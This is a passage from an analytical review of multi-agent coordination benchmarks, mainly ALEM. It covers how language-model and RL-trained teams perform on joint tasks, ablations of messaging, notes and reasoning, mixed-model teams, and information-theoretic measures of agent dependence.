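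The cause of GPT-5.4's weakness is less clear. The answer format was not to blame, because the game could read all of its actions. Nor did GPT-5.4 generally ignore its teammates, since it made more transfers than any other model. Its agents may have pursued ordinary achievements instead of joint tasks, or they may have attempted joint tasks and mistimed them. The researchers analysed the messages of Gemini and Gemma but not those of GPT-5.4, so the results don't show which explanation is right. Counting failed attempts at joint tasks would help distinguish them, which matters because an agent that seldom tries needs different training from one that tries and arrives late.

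### Which joint tasks teams complete

The coordination score combines several kinds of task, and teams found some much easier than others. They did comparatively well at handover tasks, where the second agent doesn't have to be ready when the first one acts.

Hard synchronous tasks, which fail unless two or three agents act in the same step, were more difficult. Gemini earned 18% of the available reward for them, averaged over the difficulty settings, and the next-best models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 35B, earned 9%. The agents have to choose the same target, stand on different sides of it, face it and act together. An agent that stands in the wrong place may hit a teammate. Language models are often poor at navigating grids, and in these tasks one agent's mistake wastes everyone's turn.

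Scores were lowest in construction, where teams gather materials and jointly build a shelter, a forge or a beacon. Gemini earned 7% of the available reward, no other language model earned more than 2%, and the agents trained for a billion steps earned nothing. If the three buildings were worth the same, a team could score about 7% by completing one building every five games, so even Gemini seems to have built something only occasionally.

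The trained agents failed at building shelters, though they did better than most language models at nearly everything else. They probably had enough opportunities, since every world has at least eight construction sites. But a shelter takes ten wood and five stone, and nothing rewards an agent for carrying that much. An agent that has learned to turn wood into tools as soon as possible will rarely have ten pieces left. An agent with enough materials must still bring them to a site and, at many sites, have a teammate build in the same step. Until all of this happens by chance, the agents get no sign that building is worthwhile.

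Tessera and colleagues suggest that language models have a limited advantage here because of knowledge from pretraining. A simpler explanation for some of this advantage is that their instructions list the materials for each building and the scene description gives the number of agents each site needs, while the trained agents have to discover both. Giving trained agents a small reward for collecting the materials would show whether they can learn to build once they have a reason to prepare.

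### Removing messages, notes and reasoning

To find out what the language models rely on, the researchers removed one part of the agent at a time and tested Gemini and Gemma 4 31B, the strongest open-weight model, on Hard. Scores are percentages.

| Version | Gemini, coordination | Gemini, base | Gemma, coordination | Gemma, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete agent | 17.5 | 13.8 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
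| No messages | 5.3 | 11.6 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| No notes | 13.1 | 13.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Reduced reasoning (Gemini) or none (Gemma) | 9.7 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 4.6 |

Removing messages hurt coordination scores most. Gemini's fell by 70% and Gemma's by 57%, while their base scores changed much less and in opposite directions. Agents without messages could still see joint tasks and each other's positions, so two of them might sometimes meet at the same tree and act together. That may explain the remaining coordination scores of 4% to 5%.

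The messages were mainly instructions and announcements. On Hard, 74% of Gemini's messages and 52% of Gemma's contained a command, and about 44% of each model's messages addressed a particular teammate. In one opening message, a Gemini agent proposed a tree that needed three agents, assigned each agent a side and asked everyone to wait until all were in position. Gemma's messages were shorter and more often reported the sender's own state or asked for help.

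Word counts like these can mislead, because a message that contains "next" is not necessarily a plan. Tessera and colleagues therefore also had another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judge the purpose of 2,375 messages from all three difficulty settings, without telling it which model had written them.

| Function of the message | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Refers to a joint target | 39% | 31% |
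| Asks a teammate for a specific action | 41% | 31% |
| Coordinates timing | 36% | 22% |
| Lays out several future actions in order | 51% | 20% |

Gemini's greater attention to timing fits its higher score on tasks where agents must act in the same step, but this evidence is at most suggestive because Gemini differs from Gemma in many other ways. The judge also belongs to the same model family as Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was fairly consistent when it judged a sample of the texts twice, but nobody compared its judgements with people's. On Hard alone, the difference in timing was still clear, but the differences in joint targets and requests for action could be due to chance.

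Fewer than 2% of either model's messages contained a question, and only 5% to 6% contained an acknowledgement such as "OK" or "on it", so an agent that assigns its teammates places around a tree often has to watch whether they move. Asking so few questions could be a weakness. In *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two language models each received a different half of the information needed to solve a problem, and successful pairs were more likely to have asked each other for specific facts. But ALEM's agents have less to ask about, because the game shows them their teammates' positions and health and has a separate action for requesting resources.

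Notes helped Gemini more than they helped Gemma, probably because the two models used them differently. The judge found an ordered plan in 69% of Gemini's notes and 33% of Gemma's. Gemini sometimes listed its next moves as numbered steps, whereas Gemma usually recorded its position and other facts that would appear in the next observation anyway. Gemma therefore lost little when the researchers removed its notes. Neither model wrote much about past failures. Words such as "tried" or "failed" appeared in fewer than one in ten notes, although the models had no other way to remember a failed attempt after eight steps.

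Reducing reasoning was the only change that lowered both scores for both models. Google's service did not let the researchers turn off Gemini's reasoning, so they used the low setting, which still produced about 200 tokens of reasoning per step. Gemini's messages shrank from 132 to 53 characters on average, and the share containing a command fell from 74% to 39%. Some of the lost coordination may have come from worse messages rather than worse decisions by each agent.

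With reasoning turned off entirely, Gemma began to reason in its notes instead, but this made up for only part of the loss in performance. The notes grew by half, and some contained long attempts to work out a route, with corrections. In one game, an agent noticed in its notes that it had been walking into a construction site for five steps.

### Teams of different models

In the tests described so far, every agent on a team used the same model. Tessera and colleagues also tested six teams that mixed models, and compared them with teams that each used only one of those models. On average, the mixed teams scored 3.3 percentage points lower on coordination and 1.1 points higher on the base score.

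Measured by reward, the mixed teams lost about 5.2 points on joint achievements and gained about 2.4 on ordinary ones, so their total score fell by roughly 0.8 percentage points. The first version of the study, from June 2026, tested only two mixed teams, and both had total scores within 0.1 points of the average for their members' own teams. The November revision shows that joint and ordinary scores can move in opposite directions while the total barely changes.

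The scoring rules could produce this pattern even if the models had no trouble understanding each other. One strong agent can raise the base score for the whole team, but a joint task needs two or three agents that can all reach the target and act on time. Replacing two copies of a strong model with weaker ones may therefore lower the team's score only a little on ordinary achievements but a great deal on joint ones.

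The researchers' role swap showed that it can also matter which model holds which role. This is plausible on Hard, where agents usually fail at actions outside their roles. If a weak model is the Miner, for example, the whole team may wait a long time for stone. Three different models can fill the three roles in six ways, so testing a single arrangement may mislead about how well they work together.

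Coordination scores may also be lower because models trained by different companies have different habits. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a two-player game. One player sees whether an animal is a cat or a dog and can switch a light on or off as a signal to the other, who then guesses. A correct guess earns ten points and a wrong one loses ten. The players have not agreed what the light means, so the safe choice is to give up five points to reveal the animal, which guarantees a net reward of five.

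Google's Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean "cat", so it did well when paired with a copy of itself. In one game with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Gemini considered the safe choice but signalled anyway, and GPT-5.2 treated "dog" as the light's natural meaning. Pairs of different models scored well below five on average. Hayler and colleagues attribute these low scores partly to poor reasoning about what a partner is likely to believe.

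This explanation applies less directly to ALEM, where agents can write what they mean and share a coordinate system, so "the tree at 27,23" is the same tree for everyone. Different habits could still cause timing problems. One model might announce a plan and act at once, while another waits for a reply that its teammate rarely sends. If such problems are what hold mixed teams back, a short set of shared messaging rules should help them more than it helps teams of copies of one model.

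### Collaboration between different models in other tasks

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes. Each of two agents received a map with about half the squares hidden, and they had to agree on every move. The researchers also gave both maps to a single agent, which separates the difficulty of cooperating from that of combining two maps. Almost all the models did worse with a copy of themselves than alone, including some that solved nearly every maze on their own.

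ALEM has a similar result, but it is harder to interpret because agents can pursue several goals, whereas the maze had only one. Gemma 4 31B earned a base score of 12.8% playing alone in a version of the game without joint tasks. In the complete game on Hard, a team of three earned 7.3%, a fall of 43%. The team's base score was 10.1% when the researchers withheld the rules and cues for joint tasks, so some of the fall came from a change in what the agents chose to do. Agents that walk to a tree and wait for partners have less time for ordinary achievements.

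Davidson and colleagues found that the results of mixed pairs depended heavily on which model opened the conversation. OpenAI's o3, for example, began by defining a coordinate system, stating where the route started and asking for the missing squares. The weaker GPT-4.1 mini explained the map's symbols but not how it would refer to positions. Such omissions can ruin a game. In one pair, the first agent gave the row before the column, but the second read the column before the row. Neither noticed at first because the start and goal lay on the diagonal.

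The researchers then let a stronger model write the first few messages before a weaker one took over, which closed much of the gap. A strong partner can therefore help a lot in a maze, but in ALEM the mixed teams coordinated worse than their members did with copies of themselves. Sun and colleagues also found that a strong partner helped. They tested 11 models on 32 tasks that one agent could solve if it had all the information, and the loss from working in a mixed pair was closer to the stronger model's loss than to the midpoint between the two models' losses.

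The difference may come from what the weaker partner has to do. In the mazes and in the tasks by Sun and colleagues, a strong model can set out the problem, ask for the information it needs and do most of the reasoning. The weaker model has to report its information correctly and agree to the right answer. In ALEM, a strong model can tell a teammate where to stand, but the teammate must still find its way there, stay alive and choose the right action at the right step.

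All three agents in ALEM also send messages at the same time, so none of them speaks first. Researchers could test the effect of a leader by having only the strongest model in a mixed team propose joint tasks for the first few hundred steps. If coordination improved, competing plans would be at least part of the problem, but if it stayed the same, the weaker models were probably failing to carry plans out.

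### Results for newer models

The language models that Tessera and colleagues tested on ALEM date from early 2026 or before and include none of Anthropic's Claude models. The project has a public leaderboard, but as of early December 2026 nobody had published ALEM scores for current models. The average of 6% and Gemini's 15.4% therefore describe an earlier generation and do not establish the limit of what language models can do now.

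Evidence from other tasks is mixed on whether newer models coordinate better. Sun and colleagues found that models succeeded less often when working with a copy of themselves than when working alone, but that this gap shrank steadily as models became more capable. The weakest models lost about half of their solo success, while the strongest lost much less, though still some. If this holds in a survival game, today's models should do better in ALEM than those of early 2026, even without training for teamwork.

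In the game with the cat and the dog, more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reveal the animal more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol revealed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Two small models, Qwen3 14B and OLMo 3 32B, found the safe strategy that several much larger ones missed. Hayler and colleagues conclude that neither greater ability nor more reasoning reliably improves coordination with an unfamiliar partner.

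Models also had difficulty with teamwork in more practical settings. *CoCoBench* (2026) tested 11 leading multimodal models on shared household tasks. Models with high overall scores were often weak at particular kinds of coordination, much as GPT-5.4 was in ALEM, and coordination was harder in larger teams. *Worse Together* (2026) studied five frontier models in tasks such as sharing a clinic's calendar or a computing budget. In all four settings, teams did worse than a single agent acting for everyone, and in one of them the single agent fulfilled a targeted request about twice as often. However, each agent in those teams served a different user with different goals, so some of the failures may have come from conflicts of interest that ALEM's instructions to cooperate are meant to avoid.

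## Whether a high score shows cooperation

A short argument leads from a team's score to a claim about cooperation:

1. Some achievements are possible only if several agents take part.
2. The team earned some of those achievements.
3. Therefore, its agents cooperated.

A high score on a task that requires several agents shows that they cooperated, if "cooperated" means only that their actions together produced the result. For example, if a rock breaks only when two agents strike it in the same step, a broken rock shows that two agents did so. Researchers usually want to know more, such as whether each agent acted on what it knew about its teammates and whether it would do as well with different ones. A high score doesn't establish either, because agents can also complete a joint task by chance or through a habit that works only with familiar partners.

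The argument also covers only part of the score. An ordinary achievement in ALEM counts as soon as any one agent reaches it, and soft roles let any agent try nearly everything. *TeamBench* (2026), a test of AI teams with separate roles, found that a team gains little over a capable individual when one member's success is enough, as the psychologist Ivan Steiner had predicted. A high base score is therefore weak evidence of cooperation. ALEM's coordination score is better evidence, as are the achievements in Craftax-Coop that need two roles, such as the stone sword.

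### Joint action by chance

Agents that want wood and keep hitting the same tree could complete a joint task without noticing one another. Suppose two agents stand beside a tree, facing it, and get wood only if both use the "Do" action in the same step. If they chose at random among ALEM's 60 actions, they would succeed about once in 3,600 steps. But agents use "Do" often, because it is also the action for mining, drinking and fighting. If each agent independently used it half the time, the pair would have a one in four chance at every step and a 94% chance of success within ten steps. Three agents at a tree that needs all three would have a 74% chance within ten steps.

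An experiment by Tessera and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many points teams earn by accident. On Hard, they withheld the rules and cues for joint tasks from a team running on Gemma 4 31B. The team's coordination score was 0.7%, or about one point out of 159, compared with 8.8% when it had that information. Accidents therefore explain little of Gemma's normal score. A stronger model would probably complete more joint tasks by accident because its agents would live longer and reach more of them, so it would need its own comparison.

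### Habits that depend on familiar partners

Two of ALEM's designers, Kale-ab Tessera and Amos Storkey, had already studied how agents can succeed together while ignoring each other. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) built a Prediction Game for four agents. At each step, each agent sees its two neighbours' last actions, chooses its own action and predicts the others' actions. The team earns more when the predictions are accurate, so the game appears to require close attention to teammates.

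The researchers trained agents with memory, agents without memory, and "blind" agents that received no observations, not even a record of their own past actions. They then replaced two agents in each team with partners that followed fixed cycles.

| Agents | Score with the partners they trained with | Score with two fixed partners |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and observations | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Observations only | 9.59 | 4.04 |
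| Blind, network with memory | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Blind, network without memory | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind agents did almost as well as the others because all four learned to repeat simple, predictable patterns. With unfamiliar partners, the score fell by about half for every kind of agent.

Tessera and colleagues then trained new agents alongside the fixed partners from the start. The cycles began at a random point in each episode, so agents could succeed only by working out where their partners were in the cycle. Agents with memory learned to do this, agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. So the same type of network that had ignored its teammates could learn to follow them when no easier solution worked. The researchers conclude that the fault lies in the design of such tests, not in the capacity of the networks.

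A shared habit can still be a useful form of coordination. Drivers who all keep to the same side of the road avoid collisions without predicting each other's thoughts. But this coordination can fail when someone arrives with a different habit.

Blind agents would do badly in ALEM because they would have to find trees and water on a new map every episode. ALEM also randomizes the joint tasks. Each eligible tree, rock or ore has a 25% chance of becoming a joint task, and the game then randomly picks the type of task and the number of agents it needs. Tessera and colleagues chose this design because agents can exploit recurring patterns when the requirements are fixed.

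Procedural generation prevents agents from memorising a sequence of joint actions, but they can still learn habits that work on every map. A trained Miner might always go to the north side of a joint tree because its usual teammates leave that side free. It would then get in the way of a Forager that had also learned to go north.

Researchers could check whether trained agents rely on habits that their own team developed during training. This would require no new training, only combining a Miner from one of alem-world's published training runs with a Forager and a Warrior from others. If the coordination score fell sharply and the base score did not, much of the agents' success at joint tasks would depend on those habits.

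### Measuring dependence between agents

*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) introduces several measures of whether trained agents use memory and information about their teammates. The simplest compares networks that carry a memory from step to step with networks that react only to the current observation. Memory helps if the networks that have it earn significantly more reward in matched training runs.

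The other measures use mutual information. I(X; Y) is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y, and it is zero if the two are independent. I(X; Y | Z) is the amount that X adds for someone who already knows Z. For two agents i and j, let O be an agent's current observation, A its action, H its memory, and τ its record of observations and actions up to the previous step. The main measures are:

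- **History–action relevance (HAR)**, I(Hᵢ; Aᵢ | Oᵢ), is how much an agent's memory helps to predict its action, beyond what it currently sees.
- **Private information flow (PIF)**, I(τᵢ, Oᵢ; Aⱼ | τⱼ, Oⱼ), is how much i's observations and past actions help to predict j's action, beyond j's own.
- **Action–action coupling (AA)**, I(Aᵢ; Aⱼ | Oᵢ, Oⱼ), is how closely two agents' actions in the same step are linked, beyond what their current observations explain.
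- **Directed action information (DAI)** is the average of I(τᵢ; Aⱼ | τⱼ) over an episode, or how much i's past helps to predict what j does next, beyond j's own past.

The researchers divide each measure by the uncertainty that remains about the action, which puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. A PIF of 0.2, for example, means that one agent's information removes a fifth of the remaining uncertainty about what the other will do.

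These measures vary with how information moves in a game. In one small game, a speaker sees a goal and signals to a listener that has to walk there. DAI was above 0.15 in this game, higher than in two related games, as expected when the listener's moves depend on the speaker's earlier signals.

Estimates of dependence from limited data can be above zero even when the agents' actions are unrelated. The researchers therefore shuffled the order of each agent's actions within an episode and recalculated the measures. They counted a dependence as present if the real value was higher than the average from the shuffled data.

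### Memory and teammates in 37 popular scenarios

Tessera and colleagues applied the measures to 37 scenarios from seven groups of popular tests. SMAX is a fast version of the StarCraft battles, with original and revised maps. MPE is a set of small games where agents move and may signal to one another. In MaBrax, different agents control the joints of one simulated robot. The agents learned with IPPO or MAPPO, with and without memory, across ten training runs. The table gives the number of scenarios that met each criterion.

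| Test | Scenarios | Memory raises reward | Teammate information predicts actions (PIF) | Same-step coordination (AA) | Coordination over time (DAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, revised maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| OvercookedV2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
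| All | 37 | 16 (43%) | 26 (70%) | 24 (65%) | 30 (81%) |

Agents' memories helped predict their actions in all 37 scenarios, but memory raised the reward in only 16. This is partly because agents in the five original Overcooked layouts see the whole kitchen and have little to remember. Without those layouts, memory raised the reward in half of the scenarios. The 2025 experiments had produced similar results, with memoryless agents matching agents with memory in Hanabi and beating them in MaBrax.

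The researchers conclude that success in these tests rarely requires agents both to reason from memory and to coordinate using private information. The counts support this, since at most eight of the 37 scenarios could have met all four criteria. However, the counts do not show that agents usually ignore their teammates, because most scenarios had some dependence between agents.

The results also depend on the learning algorithm. People need memory and inference to play Hanabi well, but agents trained with IPPO and MAPPO made little use of memory in the game. Tessera and colleagues accept that their measures describe what agents have learned, and that other algorithms might give different results in the same game.

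One comparison suggests that the measures track something real. OvercookedV2 deliberately hides information from some players, and the share of layouts that met the PIF criterion rose from one in five to nine in eleven. The revised SMAX maps had a similar purpose, but PIF was present in two-thirds of both the original and revised maps.

The threshold is also lenient. A value only has to exceed the average shuffled value, and one positive result from any type of training is enough, so a scenario with no real dependence could pass by luck. The findings of no dependence are therefore more convincing than the findings of dependence.

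### The same measures in ALEM

Tessera and colleagues applied the four information measures to trained agents in ALEM, starting with a single agent and then adding teammates, soft roles and finally joint tasks. They ran the complete game on Easy. The table gives averages and standard deviations over training runs.

| Version | Memory (HAR) | Teammate information (PIF) | Same step (AA) | Over time (DAI) |
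|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.355 ± 0.142 | – | – | – |
| Several agents | 0.372 ± 0.022 | 0.314 ± 0.036 | 0.017 ± 0.004 | 0.319 ± 0.057 |
| With soft roles | 0.437 ± 0.123 | 0.384 ± 0.125 | 0.032 ± 0.011 | 0.406 ± 0.128 |
| Complete ALEM | 0.641 ± 0.064 | 0.609 ± 0.148 | 0.061 ± 0.022 | 0.613 ± 0.165 |

All four measures rose as the game gained more structure, and the largest increases came with the joint tasks. The researchers take this as a sign that ALEM makes agents depend more on memory and on one another, rather than just making Craftax harder. The results are consistent with this, but the researchers reported only the size of each measure and no significance tests.

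When agents shared a world but nothing required a partner, PIF and DAI were about half as high as in the complete game, so a good deal of dependence can arise without any need to cooperate. AA was still low in the complete game, but agents may still have coordinated well, because AA averages over the whole episode and even a well-coordinated team spends most of that time on separate work.

The researchers did not apply these measures to language models, so the figures provide no evidence about how Gemini or Gemma earned its coordination score.

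### Dependence without cooperation

DAI can rise even when agents are competing. Suppose two agents are heading for the same piece of iron, and when one takes it, the other turns away to look elsewhere. The first agent's past helps predict the second's action, so DAI rises. Two agents that keep blocking each other in a tunnel would also raise it.

In their paper on the 37 scenarios, Tessera and colleagues state that the measures capture statistical dependence, not cause and effect, but they also describe a DAI above the shuffled value as "genuine causal influence". The iron example involves real influence but not cooperation. In other cases there may be no influence at all, because two agents can respond to the same event without responding to each other.

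Another problem is that PIF would be exactly zero, however well agents i and j cooperated, if the calculation fully accounted for what j sees and remembers. The agents choose their actions separately, so j's choice depends only on that information and its own random draw, and i's history could add nothing to a prediction of it. Estimates can still be positive because a calculation from limited data cannot fully account for j's history, and i's history fills some of the gap. Shuffling does not correct for this, because it also breaks the link between j's actions and j's own history. PIF may be a useful rough index of how closely two agents' situations are connected, but it does not show that one agent acted on information that only the other had.

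Changing one thing and measuring the effect gives stronger evidence. Removing messages from ALEM lowered Gemini's coordination score by 70%, so messages must have caused much of its joint success. A similar experiment could send an agent a false message about which tree its teammate is going to. If the agent went to the tree named in the message, that would show it was using the message.

Another approach is to count what agents visibly do. *Coordination Matters* (2026) proposes recording duplicated or conflicting work, completed joint tasks, how evenly agents share the work, and how many actions they waste. These counts would identify the two agents chasing the same iron as a failure. Separate counts are also useful because coordination may not be a single skill. *CoCoBench* scored GPT-5.6 on dividing tasks, doing them in order, staying out of each other's way and handing work over. The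 correlations between the four scores were all between −0.10 and 0.16, so one score barely predicted the others.

### One agent compared with a team

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a review, points out that any system can improve its success rate with enough computing power. A team of three language models makes three times as many decisions per step as one model, so its score needs to be compared with a lone agent's.

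Tessera and colleagues made this comparison with Gemma 4 31B, using the same four versions of the game but with the complete version on Hard. The model's base score was 12.8% alone, 11.4% with several agents, 10.1% with soft roles and 7.3% in complete ALEM. The confidence intervals of neighbouring versions overlap, so no single drop between them is reliable. The researchers acknowledge this and call the experiment, which used only one model, a sanity check. They take the overall fall of 43% as evidence that ALEM creates difficulties beyond those of the ordinary game.

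Despite the fall, the team earned slightly more points overall than a lone agent, though it used three agents. A lone Gemma, which had no joint tasks available, earned 12.8% of 217 points, or 27.8. In complete ALEM, the team earned 29.8 points, with 15.8 from ordinary achievements and 14.0 from joint ones.

### Low scores without a failure to coordinate

A team can coordinate perfectly and still get a low coordination score. Under the scripted policy, a single program directs all three agents, yet they earned only 17.0% of the coordination reward on Hard, slightly less than Gemini's 17.5%.

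A better program might earn much more, but given this result, Gemini's score of 17.5% doesn't mean it is 17.5% of the way to perfect coordination. Many of the points it missed are for tasks that also require agents to find rare gems, defeat strong enemies or build a forge.

Tessera and colleagues argue that basic survival is not the main obstacle for language models, because many survive for a long time and still score low. This makes early death a less likely explanation for the low scores, but it does not rule out poor exploration or navigation. A more direct test would place three well-equipped agents a few steps from a joint task and count how often they complete it. If they usually succeeded, poor exploration and mining would explain the low scores in full games. If they usually failed, the problem would be agreeing on positions and timing, or moving to the right squares.

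### Being able to cooperate and seeing the need

Language models receive ALEM's joint-task rules and cues by default. Tessera and colleagues tested how much this helps by giving Gemma 4 31B three different amounts of information on Hard. Agents could send messages in all three versions.

| Information given to Gemma | Base score | Coordination score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and names of achievements | 7.1% | 1.8% | 4.9% |
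| Guide to survival, roles, crafting and transfers | 10.1% | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| The same guide, with joint-task rules and cues | 7.3% | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The guide to ordinary play raised the base score but did not help with joint tasks. Adding the rules and cues for joint tasks raised the score from joint achievements by about 13 points and lowered the base score by about six. The gain is well beyond the margin of error, but the loss is less certain.

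Gemma's base score was also 10.1% in the version of the game with soft roles and no joint tasks. This suggests that joint tasks do little harm to ordinary play until agents learn about them and start spending time on them.

Tessera and colleagues present ALEM as a test of whether agents can "infer and execute" changing coordination requirements. For language models, the default version tests execution much more than inference, because an agent that reads "requires 3 agents" next to a tree already knows that it needs partners. Bringing those partners together is part of cooperation, but people often have to notice for themselves that a job needs help, and the default version provides little evidence of whether language models can do this.

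The low score without cues does not prove that Gemma is unable to notice when an object needs several agents. An agent that hits a three-agent tree alone gets no wood and may get no explanation. It could reasonably decide that something is wrong with the tree and try another. The version with cues also added the rules, so the result doesn't show which made the difference. A better test of discovery would give agents the rules but no cues, or mark the joint objects without explaining the marks.

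Trained agents come closer to discovering joint action for themselves. Their observations also mark joint tasks and encode the requirements, but the agents aren't told what the codes mean. They learn from reward what to do at a marked tree, which can take hundreds of millions of steps.

Tessera and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may already know from pretraining which tool mines which ore in Craftax. This knowledge could raise its base score however much information it is given. The model is less likely to have known ALEM's joint-task rules, because they are new. Future models may have read about those rules during training, so this experiment will become harder to repeat cleanly.

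### Partners, conflicts and worlds that the tests leave out

Neither benchmark tests agents whose interests conflict. Craftax-Coop gives every agent the same reward. ALEM rewards agents separately by default, but its joint tasks never let one agent gain by betraying another. On hard synchronous tasks, either everyone who takes part gains or nobody does. Soft synchronous tasks are assurance games, in which an agent can take a small, safe reward alone or try for a larger one that depends on its partners joining in. A partner may fail to arrive, but not because it would get a larger reward by breaking a promise. A high score therefore does not show how agents would behave if they could gain by lying.

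The tests also provide little evidence of how well agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Trained agents play with the teammates they learned with, and most of the language-model teams consist of copies of one model. The mixed teams begin to address this, but none included a person. The three people who played ALEM played only with one another. Neither benchmark's experiments show whether an agent that coordinates well with its own copies could follow a human's plan or explain its own.

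Another gap is that all of Tessera and colleagues' scores for complete ALEM come from teams of three, although they measured how fast ALEM runs with up to eight agents. A team of eight has 28 pairs that may need to coordinate, compared with three pairs in a team of three. Each agent would also have up to seven messages to read at every step, many of them about tasks on the other side of the map.

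The paper's acknowledged limits include the small number of games played with commercial models and the absence of models that work from images. It suggests that later work could give agents better supporting software and let them remember earlier episodes, so that researchers could see whether a team improves with experience.

All of this evidence comes from closely related games. The map changes in every episode, but trees always give wood and the Miner always makes the best pickaxes. The need for a partner is also partly artificial. *Pay for the Fault, Not the Flow* (2026) objects that many tests of coordination force agents to work together by splitting up tools or information, when the task itself does not require a division of labour. Craftax-Coop does this by reserving swords for the Warrior, and ALEM does it by randomly making a tree require three agents. These rules make a partner's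 contribution easy to detect, but agents that do well under them may still be poor at deciding how to divide a large job themselves.
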